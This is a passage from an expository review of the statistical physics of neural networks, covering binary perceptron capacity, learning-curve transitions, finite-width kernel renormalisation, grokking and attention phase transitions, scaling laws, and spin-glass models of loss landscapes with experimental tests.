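Weights restricted to +1 and −1 make the problem much harder. There are 2^N weight settings, and each random pattern rules out half of them on average, so the average number of solutions is 2^(N(1−α)). This falls below one at α = 1. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used the replica method to predict that solutions typically disappear earlier, at about 0.833. In their theory, the logarithm of the typical number of solutions, per weight, is

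s = ⟨ln 2cosh(√r z)⟩ + α⟨ln H(z√(q/(1−q)))⟩ − r(1 − q)/2

The brackets average over a standard Gaussian z, and H(a) is the probability that z exceeds a. The overlap q and a companion variable r take the values at which s is stationary. With no patterns, s is ln 2 because all 2^N settings are allowed, and it falls to zero at α = 0.833. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026) obtain the same formula in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* by adding weights and patterns to an existing system instead of taking n to zero.

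With binary weights, q is only 0.564 at capacity, so two typical solutions still differ in 22% of their weights. Solutions with continuous weights instead converge to a single point as the network approaches capacity. At α = 0.9, the number of binary solutions averaged over datasets is 2^(0.1N), yet a typical dataset has none.

Krauth and Mézard's formula for the capacity of the Ising perceptron took 37 years to prove. Ding and Sun, in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that solutions exist below the predicted value, and Huang showed that none exist above it. Each proof assumed a property of an explicit function, and only ordinary numerical calculations supported that assumption. In July 2026, Shmalo proved both properties in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* using interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps guaranteed upper and lower bounds on every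 number. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, as the formula predicted.

### The jump to perfect generalisation

Binary weights also change the learning curve. Seung and colleagues showed that in smooth networks with continuous weights, the error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. In other networks, the error can drop suddenly from a high value to zero.

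With binary weights, the error drops suddenly to zero because students close to the teacher are ruled out before more distant ones. If a student differs from the teacher in a small fraction δ of its weights, the angle between them is about 2√δ. At α = 1, such a student fits all the examples with probability about exp(−2N√δ/π), and there are about exp(N[δ ln(1/δ) + δ]) such students. For δ = 0.0001 the exponents are −0.0064N and +0.0010N, so almost certainly none of these students fits all the examples. The students that do are all far from the teacher. Their number falls as α rises, until only the teacher fits the data. With continuous weights there are always students slightly closer to the teacher, so the error falls smoothly.

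Averaging the number of surviving students puts the jump at α = 1.45, where the last ones to disappear still have an error of about 25%. The replica method puts the jump earlier. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* gives 1.245, and Barbier and colleagues, who proved the replica formula, give 1.249. A network with 1,000 binary weights therefore needs about 1,250 examples to determine the teacher's rule exactly.

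### Random inputs, known rules and typical datasets

These theorems assume inputs with independent random components. The distribution of each component matters little, as Shmalo's result holds for both Gaussian and ±1 components. Independence is a much stronger assumption, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. To build some structure into the inputs, *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) extends Gardner's theory from isolated points to sets of inputs, such as all the views of one object. Such extensions still need a statistical description of the data, which is not available ready-made for real datasets.

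The assumptions about the teacher are equally strong. The Bayes-optimal calculation assumes that the learner knows what kind of rule produced the labels and how noisy they are. Barbier and colleagues point out that the task can only become harder without this knowledge, so the errors they calculate remain a lower limit. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) relaxes the setting by giving a fraction of the training examples random labels, which the network has to memorise. The Bayes-optimal error on the rule still falls as 1/α, with a constant that depends on this fraction.

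When the student cannot represent the teacher's rule, Seung and colleagues found that the annealed approximation generally gets the shape of the learning curve wrong. The system can also enter a true spin-glass phase, in which high barriers separate many minima of nearly equal energy. Raising the temperature can lower the error on new inputs. When it does, the weights with the lowest energy are not the ones that generalise best, and minimising the energy more thoroughly makes the network generalise worse.

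Computer scientists have often preferred guarantees that hold for every distribution of inputs. The standard theory of this kind, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, bounds the error using the number of different labellings a network can produce. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues combined this approach with statistical mechanics in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. Their bounds are rigorous and use the competition between entropy and error from physics. They can be much tighter than the worst-case bounds and can reproduce sudden drops in the learning curve, which a single worst-case bound smooths over, but they require more knowledge of the problem.

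### What training algorithms reach

Gibbs learning draws the weights at random from all the settings that fit the data. Practical algorithms choose weights differently and can have different learning curves, as the review *Neural Networks* shows for the perceptron. The Hebb rule, which sums the inputs after multiplying each by its label, has an error of about 1/√(2πα). At α = 1,000 this is 1.3%, about twenty times the error of Gibbs learning. The classical perceptron algorithm corrects the weights after each mistake, and its error falls as 1/α. Minimising a convex loss with a penalty on large weights can come close to the Bayes-optimal error, according to *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*. For continuous weights, the equilibrium theory is therefore a useful guide to what a good algorithm achieves, but it does not give the error of any particular algorithm.

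With binary weights, GAMP learns the teacher's rule perfectly only when α exceeds about 1.493. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the data determine the teacher but GAMP stops at a worse solution. Barbier and colleagues call this range the hard phase. The perfect solution has the lower free energy there, but GAMP cannot reach it, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. With 1,000 weights, GAMP needs about 240 more examples than are necessary in principle. Barbier and colleagues suspect that no efficient algorithm can close this gap, but nobody has proved it.

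They also tried a rule that outputs +1 when the teacher's signal is large in magnitude and −1 when it is small. With binary weights and balanced classes, perfect generalisation is possible from α = 1, and GAMP achieves it from α = 1.566. A standard network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with far more examples and many more training steps. The equilibrium calculation correctly describes what can be learned from the data in this problem, but it would poorly predict the results of ordinary training.

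The storage problem has a similar gap. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) notes that the best known efficient algorithms for binary weights stop working strictly below capacity. Exact limits now exist for some classes of algorithm. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, showed that algorithms that must fix each weight before seeing the input components for later weights can succeed only up to a threshold between 0.327 and 0.367, less than half the capacity of 0.833. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, considered algorithms whose output changes smoothly with the data, which include many gradient-based methods. For perceptrons with a bounded, continuous loss, they determined exactly how far such algorithms can optimise that loss. They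 derived this result from a control problem for a random process, without using a Gibbs distribution over weights.

For many years, researchers were puzzled that algorithms succeed with binary weights. In *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, Gong and Li (2026) proved that a typical solution is isolated at every positive α, meaning that one has to flip a fixed fraction of the weights to reach another solution. With N weights, a solution only barely satisfies about √N of its patterns, and flipping one weight will almost certainly make it fail on some of them. In many related problems, researchers take isolated solutions as a sign that no efficient algorithm will work. But there are exceptions, and Gong and Li mention systems of equations in binary arithmetic that ordinary elimination can solve even though their solutions are isolated.

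Perceptron learning algorithms find atypical solutions, which lie in rare dense clusters. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves that if an algorithm's output barely moves when the data change slightly, and the algorithm almost always finds a solution, then it almost never finds an isolated one. A solution drawn from a Gibbs distribution at zero temperature, by contrast, is almost always isolated. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* reports that, as a result, the solutions practical algorithms find when learning from a teacher tend to generalise better than the replica method predicts for typical solutions.

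## Predicting the behaviour of multi-layer networks and transformers

A network with hidden layers computes features of its input and then combines them, and training can change the features. An equilibrium theory of such a network has to average over the hidden weights as well as the output weights, which is much harder than averaging over a single layer because the output depends on products of weights from different layers. Physicists make the problem tractable by letting the network, and usually the dataset, grow to infinity. The predictions depend on how fast the dataset grows relative to the network.

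### Infinite width and the fixed kernel

Consider a network with one hidden layer of N neurons (N now counts neurons per layer, not weights). Its output is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ v_i φ(h_i(x))

where h_i(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs to neuron i, φ a nonlinear function and v_i an output weight. If all the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, f(x) is a sum of N independent terms. As N goes to infinity, the central limit theorem makes the outputs for any set of inputs jointly Gaussian. Statisticians call such a random function a Gaussian process. Its kernel K(x, x′), the average of f(x)f(x′) over the random weights, describes it completely. Deeper networks also become Gaussian processes, and each layer's kernel follows from that of the layer below.

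To describe training, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the Gaussian distribution of the weights by exp(−E/T), where E is half the summed squared error on P training examples. At infinite width, the prediction for a new input x then has

mean = kᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹y and variance = K(x, x) − kᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹k

Here y is the vector of training labels, K is the P × P matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k is the vector of kernel values between x and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the only training example has label 1, its input has kernel value 0.5 with x, and each input has kernel value 1 with itself. At T = 0, the mean prediction is 0.5 and the variance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

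The kernel depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels. A network trained to tell cats from dogs would have the same kernel as one trained to judge the brightness of the same photographs. With infinitely many neurons, each neuron needs to change only slightly for the network to fit the data, so training leaves the features unchanged. This limit therefore leaves out feature learning, which many researchers consider the main advantage of deep networks.

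### How finite width changes the kernel

Real networks often have more training examples than neurons in a layer. In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) let the number of examples P and the layer width N grow together, with α = P/N fixed. They studied linear networks, in which each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but training it is still nonlinear because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

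Li and Sompolinsky integrated the Gibbs distribution over the output weights first and then over one hidden layer at a time, working back to the input. Each step leaves an expression of the same form with a rescaled kernel, which is why physicists call the method kernel renormalisation. For L hidden layers, and with the scale of the initial weights set to 1, the scale factor u satisfies

1 − u = α(1 − r/u^L), with r = yᵀK⁻¹y/P

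The quantity r compares the labels with the outputs of a random network. It averages 1 if a random network produced the labels, and it is smaller if the labels vary less than such outputs usually do. At infinite width, α is zero and u is 1. With one hidden layer and as many examples as neurons, u is √r, so r = 0.25 gives u = 0.5.

At zero temperature the factor cancels out of the mean prediction and multiplies the variance by u^L. In the one-example illustration, u = 0.5 would leave the mean at 0.5 and halve the variance to 0.375. A finite network therefore generalises better than an infinite one if r is below 1, and worse if r is above 1.

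Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, found the same kind of rescaling in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They tested it on small images of objects (CIFAR-10) and on handwritten digits. They sampled the Gibbs distribution with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise of equal strength in every direction. The test error rose or fell with width as predicted from the value of r.

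A single scale factor is a weak form of feature learning because it cannot make two cat pictures more alike relative to a dog picture. An infinitely wide network can also reduce its variance by penalising its output weights more strongly. *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023) therefore concludes that fully connected networks with one hidden layer and far more weights than data cannot outperform infinite-width kernels.

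In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to every patch of an image, training can change the shape of the kernel as well as its size. This is possible because the kernel is a sum over pairs of patches, and at finite width the data determine a separate factor for every pair. At infinite width, only the pairs of a patch with itself contribute. Baglioni and colleagues' predictions for convolutional networks closely matched the errors they measured on 500 handwritten digits.

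No exact solution of this kind exists for deep nonlinear networks. Baglioni and colleagues assume that each layer's kernel fluctuates like the covariance matrix of a random Gaussian sample, which gives one scale factor per layer. They compared the predictions of this finite-width theory with Langevin samples from networks of up to about ten layers, most with 200 neurons per layer. The infinite-width theory became less accurate as depth increased, while the finite-width theory usually stayed close to the sampled results. In one test on random data, the two theories' error curves crossed at about three layers, and the measured errors followed the finite-width curve on both sides.

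The theory failed when depth and α were both large. With six or more layers and 2.5 examples per neuron, networks trained on CIFAR-10 first settled into a state whose errors matched the prediction. They stayed there for up to millions of updates, then dropped to a state with lower training error and, in some cases, clearly lower test error. Four sampling methods agreed on the final state, and the drop grew with network size. The formula therefore described a metastable state rather than the equilibrium for which Baglioni and colleagues derived it.

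They also studied networks with output weights scaled down so that the hidden features had to change more. These networks' internal representations of images from the same class became much more alike. A kernel adjusted only by an overall scale factor did not capture this change accurately, but it still predicted the test error well because most of the improvement came from lower variance.

### Learning with as many examples as weights

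A hidden layer with N neurons and a similar number of inputs has about N² weights. If the number of training examples, P, grows only in proportion to N, the weights far outnumber the examples, and a fully connected network can fit the data without learning the rule that generated them. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) therefore let the width grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d, and the number of examples in proportion to d².

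The Bayes-optimal teacher–student calculation of the previous section extends to multi-layer networks, with a student that has the teacher's architecture. With little data, the best student approximates the teacher's outputs, but its hidden weights have no overlap with the teacher's. Beyond a threshold amount of data the student specialises, meaning its hidden neurons align with particular neurons of the teacher. In deeper networks each layer has its own transition, and the layers nearest the input specialise first.

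In one test, networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons had much lower errors than the best fixed kernel. They also outperformed a model with fixed random features that had about three times as many adjustable weights. These results support the claim that a fixed kernel misses something important.

Barbier and colleagues started the sampling close to the teacher's weights, so their results do not show that training finds the better solution. When training starts elsewhere, algorithms can end in worse solutions that the theory also predicts. Whether this happens depends on the teacher, especially on whether its output weights take only discrete values. As in the hard phase of the binary perceptron, the data can determine a rule that practical algorithms fail to find.

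### Grokking as a first-order transition

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones for a long time, until its test accuracy suddenly rises. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, treat grokking as a change in the equilibrium state. Their student network has one hidden layer and learns from a teacher that projects the input onto a fixed direction to get a number z and outputs z − 0.3(z³ − 3z), which has a linear and a cubic part.

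The order parameter is the overlap of each hidden neuron's weights with the teacher's direction. When the training noise is strong, the negative log-probability of this overlap has a single minimum at zero. As the noise falls, minima appear near +1 and −1 and deepen until, at the threshold, they are as deep as the one at zero. Some neurons then align with the teacher's direction, while the overlap of the others stays near zero.

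Rubin and colleagues compare this mixture to droplets forming in a vapour. Each aligned neuron reduces the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the others, so aligned and unaligned neurons coexist over a range of noise levels. The transition is first-order because the new state appears at a distance from the old one.

The control parameter combines the settings of the experiment into one number:

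u = P²a/(dσ⁴)

Here σ² is the noise level, which is proportional to temperature, and a is the average squared output weight without data. The predicted threshold is u = 30.2. For 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 hidden neurons, with the output weights used in the experiment, u is about 0.98/σ⁴, so the threshold is at σ² = 0.18.

Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks by Langevin dynamics until they judged the networks to be in equilibrium. The cubic part of the output began to grow at about σ² = 0.18, as predicted, and the change was sharper in larger networks. They tested noise levels 0.05 apart, so the measurement places the threshold only between 0.15 and 0.20. A fixed kernel would have needed about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

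This calculation explains a sudden change that occurs when the noise, the width or the amount of data varies. Grokking usually means a sudden change during one training run, and an equilibrium theory does not describe change over time. The calculation also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. In a separate experiment with 600 examples, networks with 700 hidden neurons showed a late, sharp drop in test loss. That experiment connects the transition to grokking, but the theory did not predict the length of the delay.

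For addition modulo the prime 401, a standard type of grokking task, the theory predicts that aligned neurons appear at a noise level of about 0.227 and take over at about 0.175. Rubin and colleagues did not train networks to check these values, but the predicted weight patterns agree with those from earlier experiments.

### Copy heads in attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention layers to move information between positions in a text. For each position, an attention head assigns a weight to every position and takes a weighted average of their contents. Some heads work together as an induction head. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, they predict B. In the first step, a copy head brings information about each token (a word or part of one) to the next position.

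Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, calculated when a copy head appears in a network with a single attention head, using the number P of training sequences as the control parameter. Each sequence had 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five, and the correct output at each position was the preceding token. Lavie and colleagues integrated out the weights and described the attention pattern by two numbers, one for averaging over the whole sequence and one for copying the preceding token.

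Standard attention uses the softmax function, which makes the attention weights at each position positive and makes them sum to one. This leaves only one of the two numbers free, and the negative log-probability has two minima, one close to uniform averaging and one close to copying. More data deepen the copying minimum. The two minima are equally deep at a predicted P of about 300, where the equilibrium state jumps from near-uniform averaging to near-copying.

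The measured loss also dropped abruptly near 300 sequences. Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each value of P, first with Adam and then with a form of Langevin dynamics. Adam is a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The results from both methods agreed closely with the theory. When they changed the sequence length or the vocabulary, the measured threshold followed the predicted formula.

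For linear attention, which omits the softmax function, the theory instead predicts a continuous transition to uniform averaging at about 23 sequences and a gradual shift towards copying around 322. The measured attention patterns became nonzero at about 20 sequences, although the paper's main text places this transition near 100. The shift to copying became visible beyond about 400 sequences.

Some of the linear-attention runs got stuck at a poor local minimum, and Lavie and colleagues left them out of the main results for Adam. They selected runs by loss, not by whether the attention pattern agreed with the theory. The comparison therefore confirms the theory's description of the best minimum, but not that training reaches equilibrium. A theory of ordinary training would also have to predict how many runs get stuck. The Langevin runs do not settle this, because they started from weights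 Adam had found.

All the softmax runs reached the best minimum, so they needed no such selection and are stronger evidence. The equilibrium theory did not guarantee this result, because the old minimum can survive a first-order transition and trap the network. The runs may have avoided this because training moves through the full space of weights, where it might go around a barrier that appears in the reduced description.

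Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition makes a new ability impossible to predict from measurements below the threshold. They compare separate networks trained on different amounts of data. Their calculation leaves out training dynamics, so it does not establish whether a single long training run would give any warning. Their network is also far simpler than a language model, with one layer, random tokens and the correct answer supplied at every position.

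### Scaling laws and critical points

Scaling laws, the power laws that link a large language model's loss to its size, training data and computation, resemble behaviour near a physical critical point, where quantities such as a magnet's susceptibility vary as a power of the distance from a threshold. Huang and Deng write that the regularity of scaling laws invites this comparison, but that researchers are still investigating the mechanism. Researchers cannot predict anything from the resemblance alone, because many processes produce power laws. A useful theory has to predict a scaling law's exponent from something researchers can measure before training.

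Linear regression is a simple case in which this is possible. Suppose the inputs have many independent directions of variation, and the variance in the k-th largest direction is k^−(1+b), with b above zero. A linear teacher gives all directions random weights of similar size, so each direction contributes to the output in proportion to its variance. P examples determine roughly the P directions with the largest variance, and the error comes mostly from the rest:

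Σ_(k>P) k^−(1+b) ≈ P^−b/b

A full calculation also includes directions that the student has partly learned, which changes the constant but not the exponent. If the variances fall as k^−1.5, then b = 0.5 and four times as much data halves the error. If they fall as k^−1.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. An experimenter can test this prediction by measuring the variances from the inputs alone and then checking the learning curve.

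The error in this model follows a power law without a critical point, because the data follow a power law. The error's exponent changes continuously with the data, whereas many different materials share the same exponents at a physical critical point.

The model can also include network size. If a student with M weights can use only the M largest directions, its error gains a term proportional to M^−b. Suppose training compute is proportional to M times P, and a suitable penalty on large weights prevents overfitting. The best way to use more compute is then to increase M and P in equal proportion. This matches the practice Barbier and colleagues describe for large language models, where weights and training tokens are scaled equally. The match is weak evidence for the model, because equal scaling follows for any value of b.

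The model does not predict the exponent for a real language model. Text has no single set of variances, because the variances depend on how words are represented as numbers, and a language model learns its own representation during training. Choosing variances to fit the observed loss would be circular.

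## The spin-glass model of the loss surface

An equilibrium theory describes the weights a network would eventually settle into, but training could stop at a poor local minimum long before that. This rarely happens in large networks. Training the same large network from many random starting points usually gives about the same loss each time, whereas the small networks of the late 1980s often failed to train. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2015) proposed an explanation from physics by rewriting the loss of a deep network, under a list of assumptions, as the energy of a spin glass whose minima and saddle points mathematicians had already counted.

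### From a network to a spin glass

The derivation starts from a network with H layers of weights, and so H − 1 hidden layers, and a single output. Its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. If every neuron along a path from an input to the output is on, each weight on the path simply multiplies the signal. The output is therefore a sum over paths:

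Y = q Σ_p X_p A_p w_p1 w_p2 ⋯ w_pH

Here X_p is the input at which path p starts, A_p is 1 if all the neurons on the path are on and 0 otherwise, and q is a normalising constant. The formula is exact up to this point. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, for example, has H = 3, 20,100 weights and a million paths.

Choromanska and colleagues then make five assumptions:

1. **Independent inputs.** Every path has its own input, an independent Gaussian random number. In the example, 10,000 paths really share each input, so the assumption replaces 100 numbers with a million.
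2. **Independent path activity.** Every path is active with the same probability ρ, whatever the inputs are. Averaging over the activity replaces A_p with ρ.
3. **Redundancy.** A network with only Λ distinct weight values can make nearly the same predictions, where Λ is the H-th root of the number of paths. In the example Λ is 100, so 20,100 weights share 100 values.
4. **Uniformity.** Every ordered product of H of these values occurs on about the same number of paths.
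5. **Spherical constraint.** The average square of the Λ values is fixed, so the weights lie on a sphere.

"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" cites earlier findings that up to 95% of the weights in a large network are redundant. It also reports that accuracy fell by less than 2.5% in a network trained with weights that could take only three values. The example above needs more than 95% redundancy, since 100 values for 20,100 weights leaves 99.5% of the weights redundant.

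The last step deals with the loss. For the absolute loss, |label − Y|, they set the two labels to +S and −S, where S is the largest output the network can produce. The loss is then S − Y for one class and S + Y for the other. Because the Gaussian inputs are symmetric around zero, Y and −Y have the same distribution. Apart from constants, both classes therefore give

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_(i1…iH) w_i1 w_i2 ⋯ w_iH

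where each of the H indices runs from 1 to Λ. This is the Hamiltonian of the spherical H-spin glass. The weights are the spins, which here take continuous values, and the inputs supply the random couplings. The depth H is the number of spins in each interaction.

### Counting the critical points

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and Complexity of Spin Glasses*, calculated the average number of critical points of this energy, sorted by energy and index. They used the fact that the Hessian at a critical point with a given energy is a random matrix from the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE) plus a multiple of the identity matrix that depends only on the energy. A GOE matrix is symmetric with independent Gaussian entries, and when it is large, a histogram of its eigenvalues forms a semicircle.

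Let u be the energy per spin, L/Λ. The semicircle of curvatures at a critical point is centred at −Hu and has radius 2√(H(H−1)). For H = 3 the radius is 4.90. At u = 0 the centre is also at zero, so half of all directions curve down. At u = −1 the centre has moved up to 3, and about 14% of directions still curve down. The whole semicircle is above zero once u is below −E_∞, where

E_∞ = 2√((H−1)/H)

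For H = 3, E_∞ is 1.633. Above −E_∞, the probability of finding any critical point with a fixed, small index falls as exp(−cΛ²) for some positive c, so nearly every critical point there has many directions in which the loss decreases. Below a second level, −E_0, there are almost certainly no critical points. All minima and low-index saddles therefore lie in a band between −E_0 and −E_∞. The lowest layer of the band contains only minima, the next contains minima and saddles of index 1, and so on.

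To find E_0, we need the number of minima. For H = 3, the average number with energy per spin below u grows as exp(ΛΘ(u)), and within the band

Θ(u) = ½ ln 2 − u²/8 − I(u)

The function I(u) is zero at −E_∞ and rises as the energy falls. It reflects how unlikely the smallest eigenvalue of a GOE matrix is to lie outside the semicircle. At u = −1.657 the three terms are 0.3466, 0.3432 and 0.0034, so Θ is zero and E_0 is 1.657. At the upper edge, u = −E_∞, Θ is 0.0132. To leading order, a glass with 1,000 spins therefore has about half a million minima on average, among some 10^150 critical points.

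The band for H = 3 runs from −1.657 to −1.633, a width of 1.4% of the ground-state energy. The layer that contains only minima ends at about −1.653. A random starting point has energy per spin close to zero, so a descent that stops at the upper edge of the band has covered 98.6% of the distance to the ground state. In this sense, a typical local minimum is almost as good as the best one.

The width depends strongly on depth, as the same equations show:

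| Layers of weights H | Hidden layers | Upper edge −E_∞ | Ground state −E_0 | Width relative to E_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1.414 | −1.414 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.633 | −1.657 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 9 | −1.897 | −2.135 | 11% |

When H = 2, the energy is a quadratic form with only 2Λ critical points. Two of them are minima, and both are global. The band is eight times as wide with ten layers as with three, so the model does not support the idea that greater depth brings all minima closer to the best one.

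These counts are averages over the random couplings, and a few unusual samples can inflate an average, as with the average of Z in replica calculations. But an average close to zero proves that critical points are almost certainly absent. This let Auffinger and colleagues show that the ground state is not below −E_0 for every H from 3 up, though they could prove equality only for even H. *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model* (Auffinger, 2020) shows that the number of saddles of a given index in a typical sample grows at the same rate as the average, wherever both rates are positive. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026) reports a proof by Huang and Sellke that the growth rate of the average count is zero at the ground state for a class of glasses known as 1-RSB.

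Counting critical points doesn't show where gradient descent stops. Choromanska and colleagues only conjectured that SGD ends in the band. Whether training slows down as a glass does is a separate question about dynamics.

### What the experiments tested

Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They also ran gradient descent from 1,000 starting points on spin glasses with 25 to 500 spins. In both systems, the final losses varied less as the size grew. The energies of the larger spin glasses clustered around −E_∞, as the theory suggests.

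The match for the networks is much looser. Energies in a spin glass are proportional to the number of spins, Λ, so dividing by Λ puts different sizes on one scale. The network losses did not scale this way, so Choromanska and colleagues divided them by a fitted formula, exp(αn^β), where n is the number of hidden neurons. Their histograms also show the loss on test images, whereas the theory is about the training loss.

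The networks' depth is also a problem. They had a single hidden layer, so H = 2, and the corresponding spin glass has no poor local minima at any size. Yet the smallest networks often ended with poor losses. The experiment therefore compared the networks with a different kind of spin glass from the one derived for them.

Smaller variation in larger networks would fit any account in which larger networks train more reliably. Testing the spin-glass model itself would require specific predictions made in advance, such as the loss at which low-index critical points first appear, the order in which critical points are layered by index, or the shape of the Hessian's spectrum.

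For networks with up to 100 hidden neurons, Choromanska and colleagues computed the Hessian at every solution and found that the share of negative eigenvalues was at most of the order of 1%, so SGD had avoided the high-index saddles. But the theorem concerns critical points whose index, the number of negative eigenvalues, stays fixed as the system grows. An index equal to 1% of the directions grows with the system. In the spin glass with H = 3, a critical point where 1% of directions curve down has an energy per spin of about −1.53, which is above the band.

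They also found that the correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500. They concluded that searching for the global minimum is of little use and may lead to overfitting. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation was positive at every size, so networks with lower training loss still tended to do better on the test images. Correlations also fall when one of the two quantities varies less, as training loss probably did in the larger networks. The spin-glass model has no test set, so it makes no prediction about this correlation.

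In *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes*, Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014) tested the spin glass more closely and tested networks in a different way. They ran gradient descent on the spin glass with H = 3 from 5,000 starting points for each system size. Descent stopped at widely scattered energies in small systems, but in a narrow range just above −1.633 in large ones.

In the network experiment, Sagun and colleagues trained a teacher with two hidden layers on half of the MNIST digits, then trained students to reproduce its output probabilities on the other half. A student at least as large as the teacher could copy it exactly, which they said would bring the cost to zero. Instead, the average cost levelled off as the students grew, from 0.0183 with 50 neurons in each hidden layer to 0.0168 with 1,200. They conjectured that this plateau corresponds to the upper edge of the band.

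There may be a simpler explanation for the students' positive cost. Sagun and colleagues trained the teacher with the cross-entropy loss. If they also used it for the students, even a perfect copy of the teacher would have a positive cost whenever the teacher was unsure, because the minimum of the loss is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities. They described the spin glass and the neural network as "not mathematically analogous", because spins and weights have different patterns of connection, and suggested that both are examples of a more general phenomenon.

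### Missing labels and dependent paths

In *Open Problem*, published the same year as their main paper, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) called some of the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked other researchers to find a way to drop them. Kawaguchi (2016) responded in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* and pointed out a more basic problem, which is that the loss no longer depends on the labels. The derivation absorbs them into a constant or removes them by symmetry, so it gives the same kind of landscape whether a network learns correct labels or has to memorise random ones. The ReLU function also drops out, because path activity contributes only the constant ρ. The energy also corresponds to the loss on a single random example, not to the average over a training set.

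Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, partly defend the spin-glass model. They argue that many features of training look similar across datasets, so a model without task-specific labels could still describe some phases of training. They also note that physicists have often learned from unrealistic models. These are fair reasons to study the spin-glass model, but it cannot explain differences between tasks.

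Baskerville and colleagues also examined the assumption about path activity. If neurons switched on independently and with the same probability for each input, every neuron would be on for nearly the same share of the inputs. With 10,000 inputs, about 95% of neurons would be within one percentage point of the common rate. The researchers measured these shares in fully connected and convolutional networks, before and after training, on both random data and handwritten digits. The shares were fairly similar in an untrained, fully connected ReLU network with random inputs, but varied widely between neurons in the other ReLU cases. They concluded that realistic networks can "convincingly" violate the assumption, and called the assumption the weakest link in the approach.

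"The loss surfaces of neural networks with general activation functions" extends the derivation from ReLUs to almost any activation function. The change adds a fixed, non-random term to the Hamiltonian. The total number of critical points still grows at the same exponential rate, but the energy layers are slightly less distinct. For example, saddles of index 1 or 2 can now occur in the lowest layer. The earlier result therefore wasn't specific to ReLUs. But the choice of activation function often matters a great deal in practice, so a model whose main predictions don't depend on it misses something important.

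*On the Energy Landscape of Deep Networks* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2015) derives the same Hamiltonian without assuming that paths are independent. It starts from a network with sparse random weights and shows that the dependence between paths then has only a small effect on the loss. The derivation requires both the weights and the labels to be random.

Chaudhari and Soatto also used the model to design a training method. Adding a random magnetic field to a spin glass removes minima, and above a critical field strength only one is left. For three-spin interactions, this strength is √3 times the coupling strength. Their algorithm adds the same random vector to every gradient and gradually scales the vector down. It achieved lower test error than standard methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they acknowledge, any loss function has a trivial landscape if the added term is strong enough. The improvement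 is therefore only weak evidence that the network's loss resembles a spin glass.

### Hessian spectra

The semicircle is the model's most directly testable prediction, because researchers can measure the eigenvalues of a real network's Hessian. Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, measured them in two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, after training on CIFAR-100. Both spectra had a tall spike at zero, a lopsided bulk and a few eigenvalues far outside it, rather than the predicted semicircle. The networks had around ten million weights, so small size cannot explain the mismatch.

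The outlying eigenvalues also undermine the theory of the band. Its proof requires that the extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian almost always stay close to the edge of the semicircle. Granziol showed that a few outliers violate this condition even if all the other eigenvalues follow the semicircle exactly. He also tested a less restrictive model by Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri, who split the Hessian into two parts and treated each as a random matrix. In VGG-16, neither part had the spectrum they assumed.

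Random matrices do describe a finer property of the Hessian. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, looked at the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues after rescaling the average gap to 1. For GOE matrices, a gap of size s has probability density close to

(πs/2) exp(−πs²/4)

while independent eigenvalues would give exp(−s). The difference is easy to see in small gaps. Under the first formula, only 0.8% of gaps are smaller than 0.1, compared with 9.5% under the second. Baskerville and colleagues computed every eigenvalue for small networks with up to about 20,000 weights, and the gaps agreed with the GOE formula across several architectures and datasets.

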